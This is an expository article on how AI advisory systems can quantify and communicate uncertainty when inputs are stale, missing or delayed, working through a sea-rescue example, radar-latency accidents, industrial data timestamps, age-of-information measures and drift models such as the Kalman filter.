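# How AI systems should express uncertainty when data is old, missing or delayed

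## What goes wrong when advice rests on old or missing data

An AI system that advises people works from observations of the past. A position report, a blood test or a satellite photograph may have been accurate when taken but wrong by the time the system uses it. Other data never arrives, and a poor connection may delay or lose the advice itself. Uncertainty quantification, a field shared by statistics and machine learning, provides methods for estimating how far wrong a prediction may be. Old, missing and late data make these methods less reliable, because an estimate that was right when the data was collected can be badly wrong by the time someone makes a decision.

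Military planners expect to face all of these problems at once. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes coalition operations in which conditions drift away from the system's training data, the network is slow and unreliable, and the analyst may never have used the system before. She has no time to learn how it behaves, so she has to decide case by case how far to trust it. The paper argues that she needs an estimate of the system's uncertainty to do so.

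### A search area "with 90% confidence"

In an invented case, a small sailing boat with two people aboard reports a broken rudder and its position at 10:00. No further reports arrive. At 14:00 the duty coordinator of an island rescue centre is still looking for the boat, with the help of an AI system that runs in a data centre on the mainland and uses position reports, wind and current to recommend a search area. The coordinator is the *operator*, the person who receives the recommendation and decides what to do. Since noon the satellite link between the island and the mainland has been dropping messages. One message gets through, showing a rectangle on the chart with "90% confidence" beside it.

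Rescue services have used software of this sort for years. The U.S. Coast Guard launched its Search And Rescue Optimal Planning System in 2007. According to *Advances in Search and Rescue at Sea* (2012), the system recommends search paths for several units and recalculates the lost object's probable location when a search finds nothing. *An Operational Search and Rescue Model for the Norwegian Sea* (Breivik and Allen, 2008) presents a model that simulates about 500 drifting copies of the object, each with slightly different wind, current and drift properties. The search area is the area over which the copies spread.

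The 90% figure most naturally means that the boat is inside the rectangle with probability 0.9, but the coordinator still has to ask what time the figure applies to. The last position dates from 10:00, the system drew the rectangle at 14:00, and a helicopter will reach the area at 15:00.

She might also mistake it for the chance that the search will succeed. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), an introduction for search planners, separates the *probability of containment* (the object is in the area) from the *probability of detection* (the searchers notice it, if it is there). The probability of success is the product of the two. In its example, an aircrew looking for an eight-person liferaft in clear daylight, at 500 feet and on tracks three nautical miles apart, might have a 75% chance of detecting it. If the 90% is the probability of containment and the helicopter crew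 also have a 75% chance of detection, the chance of finding the boat is 0.9 × 0.75, or about two in three. Anyone can also raise the probability of containment to 100% by drawing a larger area.

The figure may instead be a track record, meaning that the boat was inside nine in ten of the system's past rectangles. Or it may be an internal score that nobody has compared with results. The reader can't tell which from the message.

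### Four conditions that call for different responses

Several different things may have caused the coordinator's difficulty, and they need different fixes, so blaming bad data and asking for a lower percentage may not be enough.

The boat's position is an **old input**. Its *data age*, the time between the moment an observation describes and the moment someone uses it, is four hours. The position is also *stale*, because the boat may have moved far enough to matter to the search. A lighthouse's position can be decades old without being stale. Searchers can use a drift model to carry the boat's position forward and widen the search area as hours pass. Breivik and Allen's system keeps a seven-day archive of wind and current for this purpose, since people do not always report accidents immediately.

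How old data can be and still be useful depends on what it describes. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (Angelis and Boukas, 2026) presents an estimator small enough to run on a ship's drone. The estimator draws a search ellipse around a person overboard and updates it every second, using the wind and current that the ship measured at the time of the accident. Using those measurements is reasonable if the drone takes off within about twenty minutes because, as Breivik and Allen note, currents and weather systems change appreciably in hours rather than minutes. It would be rash to rely on the initial measurements when searching for a boat lost since 10:00.

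Now suppose nobody recorded whether the boat's mast is still standing, which affects how the wind pushes the boat. This is a **missing input**, so there is no earlier value to carry forward. The system can simulate each possibility and weight it, as planners do when they don't know what type of object they are looking for. Or someone can call the harbour the boat left from, which takes two minutes. The system should not fill the gap with a typical value and then draw a search area as narrow as if someone had measured it. When too much is missing, it may be best for the system to make no recommendation. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026), a set of lecture notes, includes this *abstention* among the actions open to a decision system, which can then pass the decision to a person.

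**Delayed delivery** happens after the calculation. Suppose the system uses good data to draw a good search rectangle for 14:00, but the message doesn't arrive until 14:50. The *latency*, the delay between sending and arrival, is fifty minutes, and a boat drifting at half a metre per second moves 1.5 kilometres in that time. Fresher data on the mainland would not have prevented this. The system has to calculate the area for the time when searchers will use it, and show the coordinator that time.

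After a **loss of contact**, the coordinator has no message to correct. She cannot tell whether the system has since moved its rectangle, and nobody on the mainland can tell whether she received the last one. Both sides need to have agreed beforehand how long to keep searching the last area and what to do after that. Maritime law has rules of this kind for a vessel that falls silent, and they apply without anyone first estimating a probability. The search and rescue convention, as published by the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC, 2020), defines an "uncertainty phase" in which there is doubt about the safety of a person or craft. Under the *Specific Rules* chapter of the European Union's regulation on surveillance of its sea borders, a missed position report is enough to start that phase. If attempts to reach the vessel and inquiries elsewhere then fail, an "alert phase" follows.

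At 14:00 the coordinator may face all four conditions at once. If the system only lowered its percentage from 90 to 70, she could not tell from that whether to widen the search, phone the harbour, move the rectangle or fall back on her own plan.

### Probability, coverage and calibration

The probability in a recommendation reflects the information the system has. Simeone writes the forecast as p(s | o), the probability of each possible state s given the observation o that the system has received. Here, each state is a place the boat might be. A different observation gives a different probability, even if the boat hasn't moved. The system may rightly give a 90% probability that the boat is in a particular rectangle, while a fisherman who saw a sail to the south at noon may rightly give 20%, because the system doesn't have his sighting.

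An operator often does not need a full map of probabilities. A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability, for instance "the boat has drifted between 6 and 11 kilometres, with 90% probability". A search area on a chart is a *prediction set*, which applies the same idea to a region. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval or set. Simeone distinguishes coverage that holds for each observation separately from coverage that holds only on average over all observations. Average coverage is the weaker guarantee, and it can be met even when coverage is poor on the oldest inputs.

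*Calibration* is the corresponding property of stated probabilities. If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% are true. This lets the operator plan. Simeone shows that anyone who sees only a calibrated forecast does best on average by taking it at face value, and that over many cases their results will match what they expected from it.

A forecast can meet that guarantee and still be useless. Breivik and Allen report that in field experiments, objects drifted left of the wind about as often as right. A system that gives every boat a 50% chance of drifting left is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the helicopter crew decide which way to fly. Simeone shows that any predictor that ignores its observation and always predicts the base rate, the overall frequency of each outcome, is calibrated. A good calibration record is therefore no evidence that a system's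 inputs are current, or even that it has any.

A better test has to reward honesty and information together. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem for the U.S. Weather Bureau, after what he described as more than half a century of controversy over how to grade weather forecasts. The penalty now known as the Brier score is, in the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that in cases like this one the boat is really inside the rectangle 60% of the time. A system that states 0.9 then pays, on average,

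0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.

If it had stated 0.6, its penalty would have been 0.24, and no other figure would have given a lower one. Waghmare and Ziegel call a scoring rule *strictly proper* when a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by stating the probability she believes. Under such a rule, exaggerating her confidence increases her expected penalty.

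The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes how the Brier score splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss. Of the 0.33 penalty above, 0.09 is calibration loss, the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6, and recalibration could remove it without new observations. The other 0.24 is refinement loss, which only better information would reduce. The base-rate system's "50% left" receives a penalty of 0.25 every time, while a system with a recent sighting that states 90% for one side and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09. Both have zero calibration loss, so the difference is all refinement loss. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) quotes the principle that forecasters draw from this, which is to maximise sharpness (how narrowly the forecast concentrates its probability) "subject to calibration".

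### Randomness in the world and lack of information

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information. On the usual definition, which Tomsett and colleagues follow, more data will reduce epistemic uncertainty.

As an observation ages, the first kind of uncertainty turns into the second. At 10:00, the boat's position four hours later depends on gusts and eddies that nobody can foresee, so no instrument could determine it. By 14:00 the gusts have blown and the boat is in one definite place, but the system does not have its position. The cloud of simulated boats and the 90% area may look the same at both times, but at 14:00 the coordinator can reduce the uncertainty, because one sighting would shrink the area to almost nothing.

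This is a little too simple, because much of the uncertainty came from information that was missing from the start. In Breivik and Allen's model, each simulated boat has its own drift properties, which represent things like how heavily it is loaded and stay fixed throughout. The model draws new wind and current errors at every step, so they mostly cancel out. The fixed properties contributed about a hundred times as much to the spread of positions as those errors did, and switching the errors off changed the spread by less than 2%. On this model, a good description of the boat at 10:00 might have narrowed the search more than a better wind forecast. But this comparison depends on the errors cancelling out at each step, and deviations in real currents last longer, about two days in the upper ocean by the estimates that Breivik and Allen cite. The model may therefore understate how much currents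 add to the spread.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as missing knowledge also depends on who is modelling. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which seems like pure chance until someone measures the coin's full physical state, and concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct only within a given model. The drift models are another example. Breivik and Allen choose at random, once for each simulated object, whether it goes left or right of the wind. This makes the side a fixed fact that the searchers don't know, and for a sailing boat it produces two separate search areas. Angelis and Boukas, who simulate a person in the water, treat the side as continuing chance by drawing it again at every time step, so the sideways pushes largely average out. The resulting areas call for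 different searches.

Calling uncertainty "epistemic" doesn't guarantee that more data will help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains however much more of the usual data is collected, but disappears with a single observation of a different kind. The question of which side of the wind the boat took is much like this. Records of ten thousand other boats would leave the odds at fifty-fifty, while one radar contact would settle it. Researchers also disagree on how to measure the uncertainty left when only two candidates remain. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that epistemic uncertainty is then large if it means disagreement between the candidates, and close to zero if it means the number of candidates remaining.

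The coordinator can leave that dispute to the theorists, as long as she learns which observation would change the answer and whether anyone can still get it in time. She can't learn either from "90% confidence". Three questions remain open for anyone in her position. How uncertain should the system be when its inputs are this old and have these gaps? What should it report besides a percentage? And how should she interpret its message, or the lack of one, while the link is failing?

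## The age of data and what a timestamp measures

A system needs to know how old its data is before it can work out how uncertain to be about it. The time printed beside a reading may not be enough to determine this, because one observation gets several timestamps before it reaches the person who uses it.

The drift calculation for the missing boat needs the wind as well as the last position. Suppose the wind comes from a weather buoy, and the buoy's reading for the hour up to noon affects a search area that the coordinator sees at 14:00. At least six times belong to that reading:

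| Time | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11:00–12:00 | The wind blew past the buoy |
| Measurement | 12:01 | The buoy averaged the hour's readings |
| Processing | 12:25 | A weather office combined them with other readings in a wind map |
| Sending | 12:40 | The office sent out the map |
| Receipt | 12:50 | The data centre on the mainland received it |
| Display | 14:00 | The coordinator saw the search area calculated from it |

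The label "wind data: 12:50" would be true, and useful to an engineer checking whether the feed works. But the coordinator wants to know when the wind blew, and the label would make the data look 70 minutes old to her when even the newest part is two hours old.

*Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age* (Bass, Maciejewski and Reeves), a poster from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its research partners, explains that the timestamp on a weather product usually gives the time when someone processed or issued it. Users generally understand that time has passed since then and allow for it, but they think less about how old the data already was at that point.

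### "One minute old"

Pilots in the United States can receive a *mosaic* in the cockpit, a single weather picture assembled from the scans of many ground radars in the national NEXRAD network. The display shows the mosaic's age in minutes. In June 2012, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) warned pilots in its safety alert *SA-017* that this age is counted from when the service provider created the mosaic, so the weather in the picture is always older than the age on the screen.

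Much of the extra age builds up before the displayed age starts counting. Dumont, Kessinger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nulled NEXRAD Radar Latency Research* that a radar scans at one angle after another, taking five or six minutes to complete the set, and that most systems wait for the full set before processing it. The scans must then be sent to the weather service and combined with those from other radars. A new mosaic may also contain no new data from some radars, so the displayed age can reset to zero while part of the picture stays the same. In extreme cases, the oldest radar data was 15 to 20 minutes older than the displayed age, although the NTSB did not believe such cases were typical.

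The NTSB had recently investigated two fatal accidents in which this imagery was available to the pilots. On 25 March 2010 a helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee. Its display had received one radar image, about halfway through the flight. The label gave an age of about one minute, but the weather in the image was about five minutes old. The image showed severe weather about seven miles from the home base where the pilot was trying to land, but the weather was just crossing the base. The storm would have had to move at about 84 miles an hour to cover that distance in five minutes, so it may also have grown towards the base.

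On 19 December 2011 a light aircraft broke up in flight near Bryan, Texas. The pilot and four passengers died, according to *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, a report by the American pilots' association AOPA. The pilot had been diverting around bad weather. The images he probably received showed him flying along the edge of the rain, clear of it, but he flew into a shower that was still developing. The last three images should each have shown an age of one minute on arrival, but the weather in them was about six, seven and almost eight minutes old.

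Neither case proves that the label caused the crash. The NTSB worked out what the Texas pilot's display should have shown, but nobody knows how he read it. Bass and colleagues go further and write that pilots who relied on the timestamp flew into thunderstorms without knowing how old the data was. Neither pilot could have found the true age on the screen. The NTSB found that pilots' guides contained general warnings about delay but no details of how far the displayed age could differ from the real one. The gap was already publicly known. Air Facts Journal reprints a remark from a 2003 issue of *Flying* magazine that nobody had been able to explain how the displayed age related to the last radar sweep.

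Warnings have limits too. A writer for Aviation Week thinks hardly any pilot can still be unaware of the delay in NEXRAD weather radar images, but found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentions NEXRAD. Several involved misinterpretation by the pilot.

Another remedy is to estimate where the storm probably is now and show that, as the rescue centre does with the boat. Dumont and colleagues built a picture that updates every minute from the previous six minutes of scans, then moved each storm along its measured path. Over 15 minutes the errors were about 1.5 kilometres. Adding a model of how storms grow and decay did not improve the forecast, and the Texas pilot's shower was growing. The benefit to pilots is also uncertain. Thirty people judged their distance from a storm using either corrected images or images 7 or 11 minutes old. The delay made their estimates vary more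 but had no consistent effect on their speed or confidence.

### Which part's age to show

The age of the data in a mosaic varies from place to place. In a mosaic from 7 December 2017 that Bass and colleagues mapped, the data was three to four minutes old over central Louisiana and more than 13 minutes old around the point where Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas meet.

Suppose a pilot's route crosses three areas where the data is 3, 4 and 13 minutes old, and the provider built the mosaic one minute ago. The route is clear only if it is clear in all three areas, so the conclusion "my route is clear" depends on data that is 13 minutes old. One minute is only the time since the software ran. The average age, just under seven minutes, would make the data for the third area look newer than it is.

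A composite should therefore show the age of its oldest decisive part. If uᵢ is the time that part i describes, and D is the set of parts on which the decision depends, the age to show at time t is

max (t − uᵢ), taken over the parts i in D.

Without the restriction to D, one broken radar 500 miles from the route could make the whole mosaic look an hour old, and pilots might learn to ignore the age shown. A part is decisive only if it could have become outdated, so the ground heights on the same screen don't count.

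By this rule, the coordinator's search area should show the time of the boat's last position beside the time of the calculation.

A single age for the whole image still can't show that an area observed four minutes ago, where a thunderstorm is building, may be more dangerous than an area of settled air observed 13 minutes ago. The FAA and its partners have considered letting users point at any spot on the image to see how old its data is, or giving them a separate map of ages.

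### Writing the age on the screen

Once a display has the right time, its designers still have to choose how to show it. The dissertation *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment* compared three formats: the *direct age* (such as "12 min"), a clock, and the time in UTC, the standard time used in aviation. Its 21 participants saw pairs of radar images with short, medium or long delays, and used the timestamps to decide which image was more recent. They were fastest and most accurate with the direct age. A UTC time takes more work because someone who reads "19:48" at 20:03 has to know the current time in UTC and subtract across the hour.

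A pilot has to judge which image is newer and also work out where the storm has gone. Liu, Wang and Li (2024) tested the second task in *The Effect of Time Display Format on Cognitive Performance*, comparing digital clock times with an analogue dial that had two minute hands. One hand showed the time of the image and the other showed the present time, so the gap between them showed the delay.

In the first experiment, which involved no radar images, the researchers analysed results from 24 students who judged whether a time had moved forwards or back and by how many minutes. The students took 3.8 seconds to judge the direction with the dial and 5.9 seconds with digital times. They gave the right number of minutes 97% of the time with the dial and 91% of the time with digital times.

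In the second experiment, 48 students estimated the present distance between an aircraft and a storm from an old image, the delay and the two speeds. Half worked under time pressure, and their estimates were off by an average of 14 nautical miles with the dial and 22 with digital times. Errors of that size are serious for a pilot, since AOPA's safety institute recommends staying at least 20 nautical miles from thunderstorms. The average error grew with the delay, from about 5 nautical miles for delays of up to ten minutes to 30 for delays of more than twenty. Without time pressure, the format did not significantly affect accuracy, although students were still faster with the dial.

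Liu and colleagues present their result as contradicting earlier findings in favour of digital displays, but their digital format was a pair of clock times that the student had to subtract. They did not test showing the age directly, which needs no subtraction, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Their participants were also students looking at still pictures with no other task. On this evidence, designers have good reason to show the delay itself but little basis for choosing between a number and a dial. A better format would not have fixed the display in the Texas aircraft, because the pilot would still have read "one minute".

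### Marks that travel with a value

The readings that machines exchange in factories and power grids can carry information about their time and quality. OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data, gives a value two timestamps, which the OPC Foundation's *DataValue* defines. The *source timestamp* should give the time when the value or its status last changed. The *server timestamp* gives the time when the value reached the server, the computer that passes it on, or was last known there to be accurate.

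A value's source timestamp and server timestamp can differ widely. In the OPC Foundation's example, a device checks a value every half second but reports only changes, and its last report came three minutes ago. As long as the connection is good, no report means no change, so the server renews its own timestamp every half second. Anyone who calculated the value's age from the source timestamp would think current data was three minutes old.

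When the connection fails, the server timestamp can make an old value look recent. The server then gives the value a status meaning "no communication, last usable", which means it was the last good value and may no longer be current. According to the OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes*, the server timestamp now gives the last time the server checked the connection, and the time the value was last verified is no longer available. If the server keeps checking a dead link, a display that calculates age from this timestamp could keep showing an age of a few seconds for a value that is hours old.

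Another OPC UA status, "last usable value", means that whatever was updating the value has stopped, for instance because someone has removed the link between two variables. The OPC Foundation expressly rules out using it to mark stale data, which the receiving program has to detect from the timestamps. In an older OPC standard, the same phrase meant that the value was stale, as a support page from the equipment maker Schneider Electric shows, so engineers who know one version could easily misread the other.

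IEC 61850, a standard for electricity substations, marks old data more directly. Its "old data" flag turns on when no update has arrived within a set interval, which means the value may have changed since the last one (IEC, 2020). An "allowed age" stored with the value can set the interval. According to LF Energy's *Quality information*, a guide to these marks, the flag also turns on when equipment fails and stops sending updates. If an operator has frozen the value on purpose, a second flag turns on as well, so the reader can tell a deliberate freeze from a broken link. The timestamp has its own quality marks, which show whether the clock was synchronised and how accurate it was. These matter because an age calculated from two clocks that disagree will be wrong by the difference between them.

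These marks can disappear when a computer combines several values into one. UCAIug's *Propagation of detailQual*, an entry in a users' group's issue tracker, records that under guidance for IEC 61850, engineers were not supposed to pass the detailed flags, which include "old data", on to calculated results. Another committee asked for an exception for phasors, which are measurements of alternating current calculated from many samples, because the recipient needs to know the quality of those samples. In 2023 the working group softened the wording to "typically" not passed on. Detail can also disappear in translation between standards. iTeh's *EN 62361-2* (2013) describes a standard written partly to document where that happens. So someone who receives a calculated value without warning flags can't assume that its inputs were current.

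### Age of information over time

So far, each age has belonged to one moment. To judge a link over a whole day, engineers need a measure that follows the age as updates arrive or fail to arrive. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012), in *Real-time status*, asked how often a source should send updates to someone who wants to know its current state. Researchers now call the measure they use for this *age of information*. In the notation of Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, it is

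Δ(t) = t − u(t),

where t is the present time and u(t) is the time at which the source generated the newest update received so far.

Suppose the missing boat had carried a beacon that sent its position every 30 minutes, and each message took 10 minutes to arrive. The latest position received would be 10 minutes old when it arrived and 40 minutes old when the next one replaced it. A plot of its age against time would look like the teeth of a saw, and the average age would be 25 minutes, halfway between 10 and 40.

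Yates and colleagues give a general formula. If Y is the interval between the updates that get through, T is the delay of each, and E[·] means the average, then

average age = (E[YT] + E[Y²]/2) / E[Y].

For the beacon, this is (30 × 10 + 900/2) / 30 = 25 minutes.

If one message goes missing, the age climbs past 40 minutes to 70 before the next message arrives, and for those last 30 minutes it is 30 minutes higher than it would have been. Over a four-hour watch, this raises the average age only from 25 to 28.75 minutes. Engineers also use the *peak age*, the age just before each update arrives, partly because its average is easier to calculate. The average peak age rises only from 40 to about 44 minutes. Neither average shows that the coordinator's latest position was at one point 70 minutes old, so a safety requirement should also limit the maximum age.

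Irregular gaps raise the average age because the formula squares Y. If a beacon delivers one message exactly every hour, the average age of its data is 40 minutes. A beacon that sends a message every half hour, with a one-in-two chance of losing each, also delivers one an hour on average, but the average age of its data is 55 minutes.

Sending fewer messages can give the receiver fresher information. Yates and colleagues explain that if a source sends as fast as it can, messages queue in the network and are already old when they arrive.

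### Why age is not uncertainty

Ten minutes after someone sees a coastline and an airliner, the coastline is in the same place, but the airliner, flying at 450 knots, may be 75 nautical miles away. If nobody knows its course, it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 17,000 square nautical miles. A fixed age limit treats both observations the same. One cockpit system that Liu and colleagues describe marks radar images green when the delay is under five minutes, yellow from five to ten and orange-red after that, however fast the storm is moving.

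Uncertainty also doesn't have to grow in proportion to age. Yates and colleagues distinguish stable systems, in which the error of an estimate levels off as the data ages, from unstable ones, in which it grows exponentially. The error levels off for wind speed, for example. Last week's reading and last month's are about equally poor guides to this afternoon's wind, and neither is much better than the seasonal average. Engineers can allow for these patterns with a penalty that stays level or rises as the data ages, but they first have to know how the thing they are tracking behaves.

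Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, object that age counts against a receiver even while its picture is perfectly correct. The obvious alternative is to count only errors, but then an error that has lasted 100 time steps is no worse than one that has lasted a single step. Their example is a monitor that shows a normal temperature while a machine overheats, which does more damage the longer it continues. They combine the two ideas in the *age of incorrect information*. In its simplest form it is

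(t − V(t)) × 1{X̂(t) ≠ X(t)}.

Here X(t) is the true state, X̂(t) is the receiver's estimate, and V(t) is the last time the estimate was right. The second factor is 1 when the estimate is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose the last update, generated at 12:00, reported a normal temperature, and the machine starts to overheat at 12:40. At 12:30 the age of information is 30 minutes and the age of incorrect information is zero. At 13:00 the two ages are 60 and 20 minutes.

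Designers can adapt both factors, for example by ignoring errors below a certain size or by letting the penalty grow exponentially where a wrong estimate quickly becomes dangerous. An earlier variant, the *age of synchronization*, starts rising when the source has something new to send. But as Maatouk and colleagues point out, it doesn't take the receiver's current estimate into account. If the machine cooled down again before any message arrived, the receiver's estimate would be correct by chance, and the age of incorrect information would return to zero while the age of synchronization would not.

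The measure is most useful for deciding when to send updates. Maatouk and colleagues show that if transmissions used no power, a sender could minimise the average age, the error and the age of incorrect information together by updating all the time. When power is limited, the sender has to choose which updates are worth the power they use. A battery-powered beacon could save its messages for times when the receiver's information is wrong.

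A receiver can't calculate the age of incorrect information, because the formula requires the true state, which the receiver doesn't know. In the model of Maatouk and colleagues, the sender can calculate it, because it observes the true state and acknowledgements tell it exactly what the receiver has. But the model assumes that every acknowledgement arrives instantly, which wouldn't happen on the coordinator's failing satellite link. *Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) applies the measure to senders that get no acknowledgements, and calculates long-run averages, including how long a receiver typically stays wrong. Averages like these can help a designer compare links, but to judge one old position, the coordinator needs the probability that it has become wrong, which depends on how fast things change as well as on the age of the data.

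## How uncertainty grows between updates

A system needs a model of change to work out how uncertain an old observation has become. This model is a rule for how the thing observed tends to move or switch over time. The calculation depends on whether the thing can change by any amount, like the missing boat's position, or has only two states, like the helicopter's airfield, which is either closed by fog or not.

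### Predicting and correcting a position

Engineers track aircraft, ships and spacecraft with the Kalman filter, a method from the 1960s. In a one-dimensional example, the filter estimates the boat's distance downwind of its 10:00 position. It stores its best estimate, x, and a variance, V, which is the square of the standard deviation.

As time passes, a *prediction* step moves the estimate by the expected drift d and adds Q, the variance of the drift that nobody can foresee:

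x⁻ = x + d

V⁻ = V + Q.

When an observation y arrives, with error variance R, an *update* step moves the estimate towards it:

K = V⁻ / (V⁻ + R)

x = x⁻ + K(y − x⁻)

V = (1 − K)V⁻.

The *gain* K lies between 0 and 1. When the prediction is much less certain than the observation, K is close to 1 and the new estimate almost equals the observation.

Suppose the 10:00 position had a standard deviation of 0.5 km, so V starts at 0.25 km². The boat is expected to drift at half a metre per second, or 1.8 km an hour, and unforeseen drift adds 4 km² of variance per hour. By 14:00 nobody has seen the boat again, so the filter has only made predictions. It estimates that the boat is 7.2 km from its 10:00 position, with a variance of 0.25 + 4 × 4 = 16.25 km² and a standard deviation of about 4.0 km.

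A fishing crew then report the boat 10 km downwind, with a standard deviation of 1 km. The gain is 16.25/17.25 = 0.94, which moves the estimate to about 9.8 km. The variance falls to 0.94 km², and the standard deviation to just under 1 km.

If the report gets lost on the way to the mainland, the filter skips the update and keeps predicting. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) derives this rule by treating a lost message as an observation with unlimited error. As the error variance R grows without limit, the gain K shrinks to zero and the update leaves the estimate unchanged.

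A late report is still useful if the system knows when the crew saw the boat. If they saw it at 13:00 but the message arrives at 14:00, the filter should apply the sighting at 13:00 and then predict forward an hour, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 km. A system that treated the sighting as current would give a standard deviation less than half as large and omit an hour of drift.

### Random drift and steady drift

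In the calculation above, the unforeseen drift in one hour is independent of the drift in the next. A gust may push the boat farther than predicted at 11:00 and a lull may follow at noon, so the errors partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance of the total error is proportional to time and its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of time.

Now suppose that the boat drifts at a steady speed, and the system's estimate of that speed has a standard deviation of 2 km/h. If the boat drifts 2 km/h faster than estimated, it moves another 2 km ahead of its predicted position every hour, and these errors add up instead of cancelling. After four hours the variance is 0.25 + (2 × 4)² = 64.25, and the standard deviation is about 8.0 km. The standard deviation grows almost in proportion to time, and would grow exactly in proportion if the starting position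 had no error.

| Hours since last position | Standard deviation, random drift | Standard deviation, unknown steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 km | 2.1 km |
| 4 | 4.0 km | 8.0 km |
| 9 | 6.0 km | 18.0 km |
| 16 | 8.0 km | 32.0 km |

After one hour the two models give the same standard deviation, so a developer who tested them only on hourly reports could not tell from the size of the errors which was right. After sixteen hours one model's standard deviation is four times the other's. This difference also explains why, in Breivik and Allen's simulations, fixed drift properties mattered much more than wind and current errors that changed at every step.

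A sighting also helps for longer if the speed is steady than if the drift is random. With random drift, the fishing crew's report doesn't help predict the drift over the next few hours, and by 18:00 the standard deviation is back to 4.1 km. With a steady speed, the filter can estimate that speed fairly well from two positions four hours apart, and the standard deviation at 18:00 is only about 2.0 km. The filter has to estimate speed as well as position to get this benefit.

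The Kalman filter describes the boat's position with a single bell curve, which cannot represent two separate search areas to the left and right of the wind. Rescue services avoid this problem by simulating many possible boats. The U.S. Coast Guard's simulation software also takes the crew's intentions into account, according to *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (2019). The same reasoning about random and steady errors applies to each simulated boat.

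### Speeds that wander and return

A ship under way fits neither model well. Its speed changes a little with waves and wind, but the crew generally bring it back to the speed that saves fuel.

Tracking software commonly uses the *nearly constant velocity* model, in which small random changes in speed accumulate. *Pattern of life model parameterization for exploitation in Command and Control systems* (Millefiori, Braca and Horn, 2019) points out that nothing in this model limits the speed, and that the variance of the position grows with the cube of time. This hardly matters when a radar detects the ship again within seconds, but it matters when the next report is hours away.

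They instead use the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the velocity wanders but tends to return to a typical value. The farther it has strayed, the stronger the pull. If σ measures the strength of the random disturbances and γ the rate at which deviations fade, the variance of the position along one axis after time t is

V(t) = (σ²/γ³) f(γt), where f(s) = ½(2s + 4e^(−s) − e^(−2s) − 3).

For short gaps, f(s) is close to s³/3, and the two models agree. Over long gaps, f(s) approaches s − 1.5, so the variance grows only linearly with time.

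Suppose a ship's speed typically strays 1.8 km/h from its cruising speed, and the deviations fade over about an hour. Four hours after a precise report, this formula gives a standard deviation of 4 km for the ship's position, while the nearly constant velocity model with the same disturbances gives 12 km. After a day, the formula gives 12 km and the nearly constant velocity model gives 173 km.

Real traffic supports the smaller figures. In *Modeling Vessel Kinematics Using a Stochastic Mean-Reverting Process for Long-Term Prediction* (2016), Millefiori, Braca and colleagues analysed a large body of ship movements and reported that, as the prediction time increases, the mean-reverting model describes most commercial traffic better than the nearly constant velocity model does. *Deep Learning Methods for Vessel Trajectory Prediction based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) also notes that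 the nearly constant velocity model tends to overstate the uncertainty of long-range predictions.

*Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (2016) describes how the method has also been used for northern fur seals, with a Kalman filter giving prediction intervals for a seal's position at times when nobody observed it. *Lagrangian Time Series Models for Ocean Surface Drifter Trajectories* (2013) uses related processes for objects drifting on the ocean surface, including a version that allows the motion to oscillate. These objects are closer to the missing boat's situation, since the boat has no crew holding a course.

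### States that switch on and off

At 10:00 the coordinator heard that the helicopter's airfield was open. Fog can close it and then lift again. Let λ be the rate at which an open airfield closes and μ the rate at which a closed one reopens, both per hour. If P(t) is the probability that the airfield is open t hours after the report, then

dP/dt = −λP + μ(1 − P).

The first term is probability lost through closing, and the second is probability regained through reopening. They balance when P equals

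π = μ/(λ + μ),

which is the base rate, the share of the time that the airfield is open in the long run. Subtracting π from P leaves a difference that shrinks at the rate λ + μ. The difference starts at 1 − π, because the airfield was certainly open at the time of the report. Therefore

P(still on) = π + (1 − π)e^(−(λ+μ)t).

If both rates are 0.1 per hour, the airfield typically stays open for ten hours and closed for ten, and π is 0.5. The probability that it is open is 0.91 after one hour, 0.68 after five and 0.50 after a day. If the coordinator wants at least an 80% chance that the airfield is open, she can rely on the report for about two and a half hours.

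"Still on" here means on at time t, even if it was off at some point in between. The chance that the airfield has stayed open the whole time is e^(−λt), which is only 0.09 after a day. A pilot who wants to land needs the probability that the airfield is open now, while someone who needs to know whether a refrigerator has kept vaccines cold since yesterday needs the probability that it has run without interruption.

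As a report ages, confidence in it should fall to the base rate, which may be high. With λ at 0.1 and μ at 0.9, the airfield is open 90% of the time, so even after a very old report of "open", the probability that it is open is still 0.9. After a report of "closed", that probability rises to 0.89 in five hours. A system that simply marks down old data might instead let its confidence fall towards zero. But a 0% chance that the airfield is open means certainty that it is closed, and a day-old report that it was open is no evidence for that. The probability should fall to zero only for something that can't come back on, such as a distress flare that has burned out, because μ and therefore the base rate are then zero.

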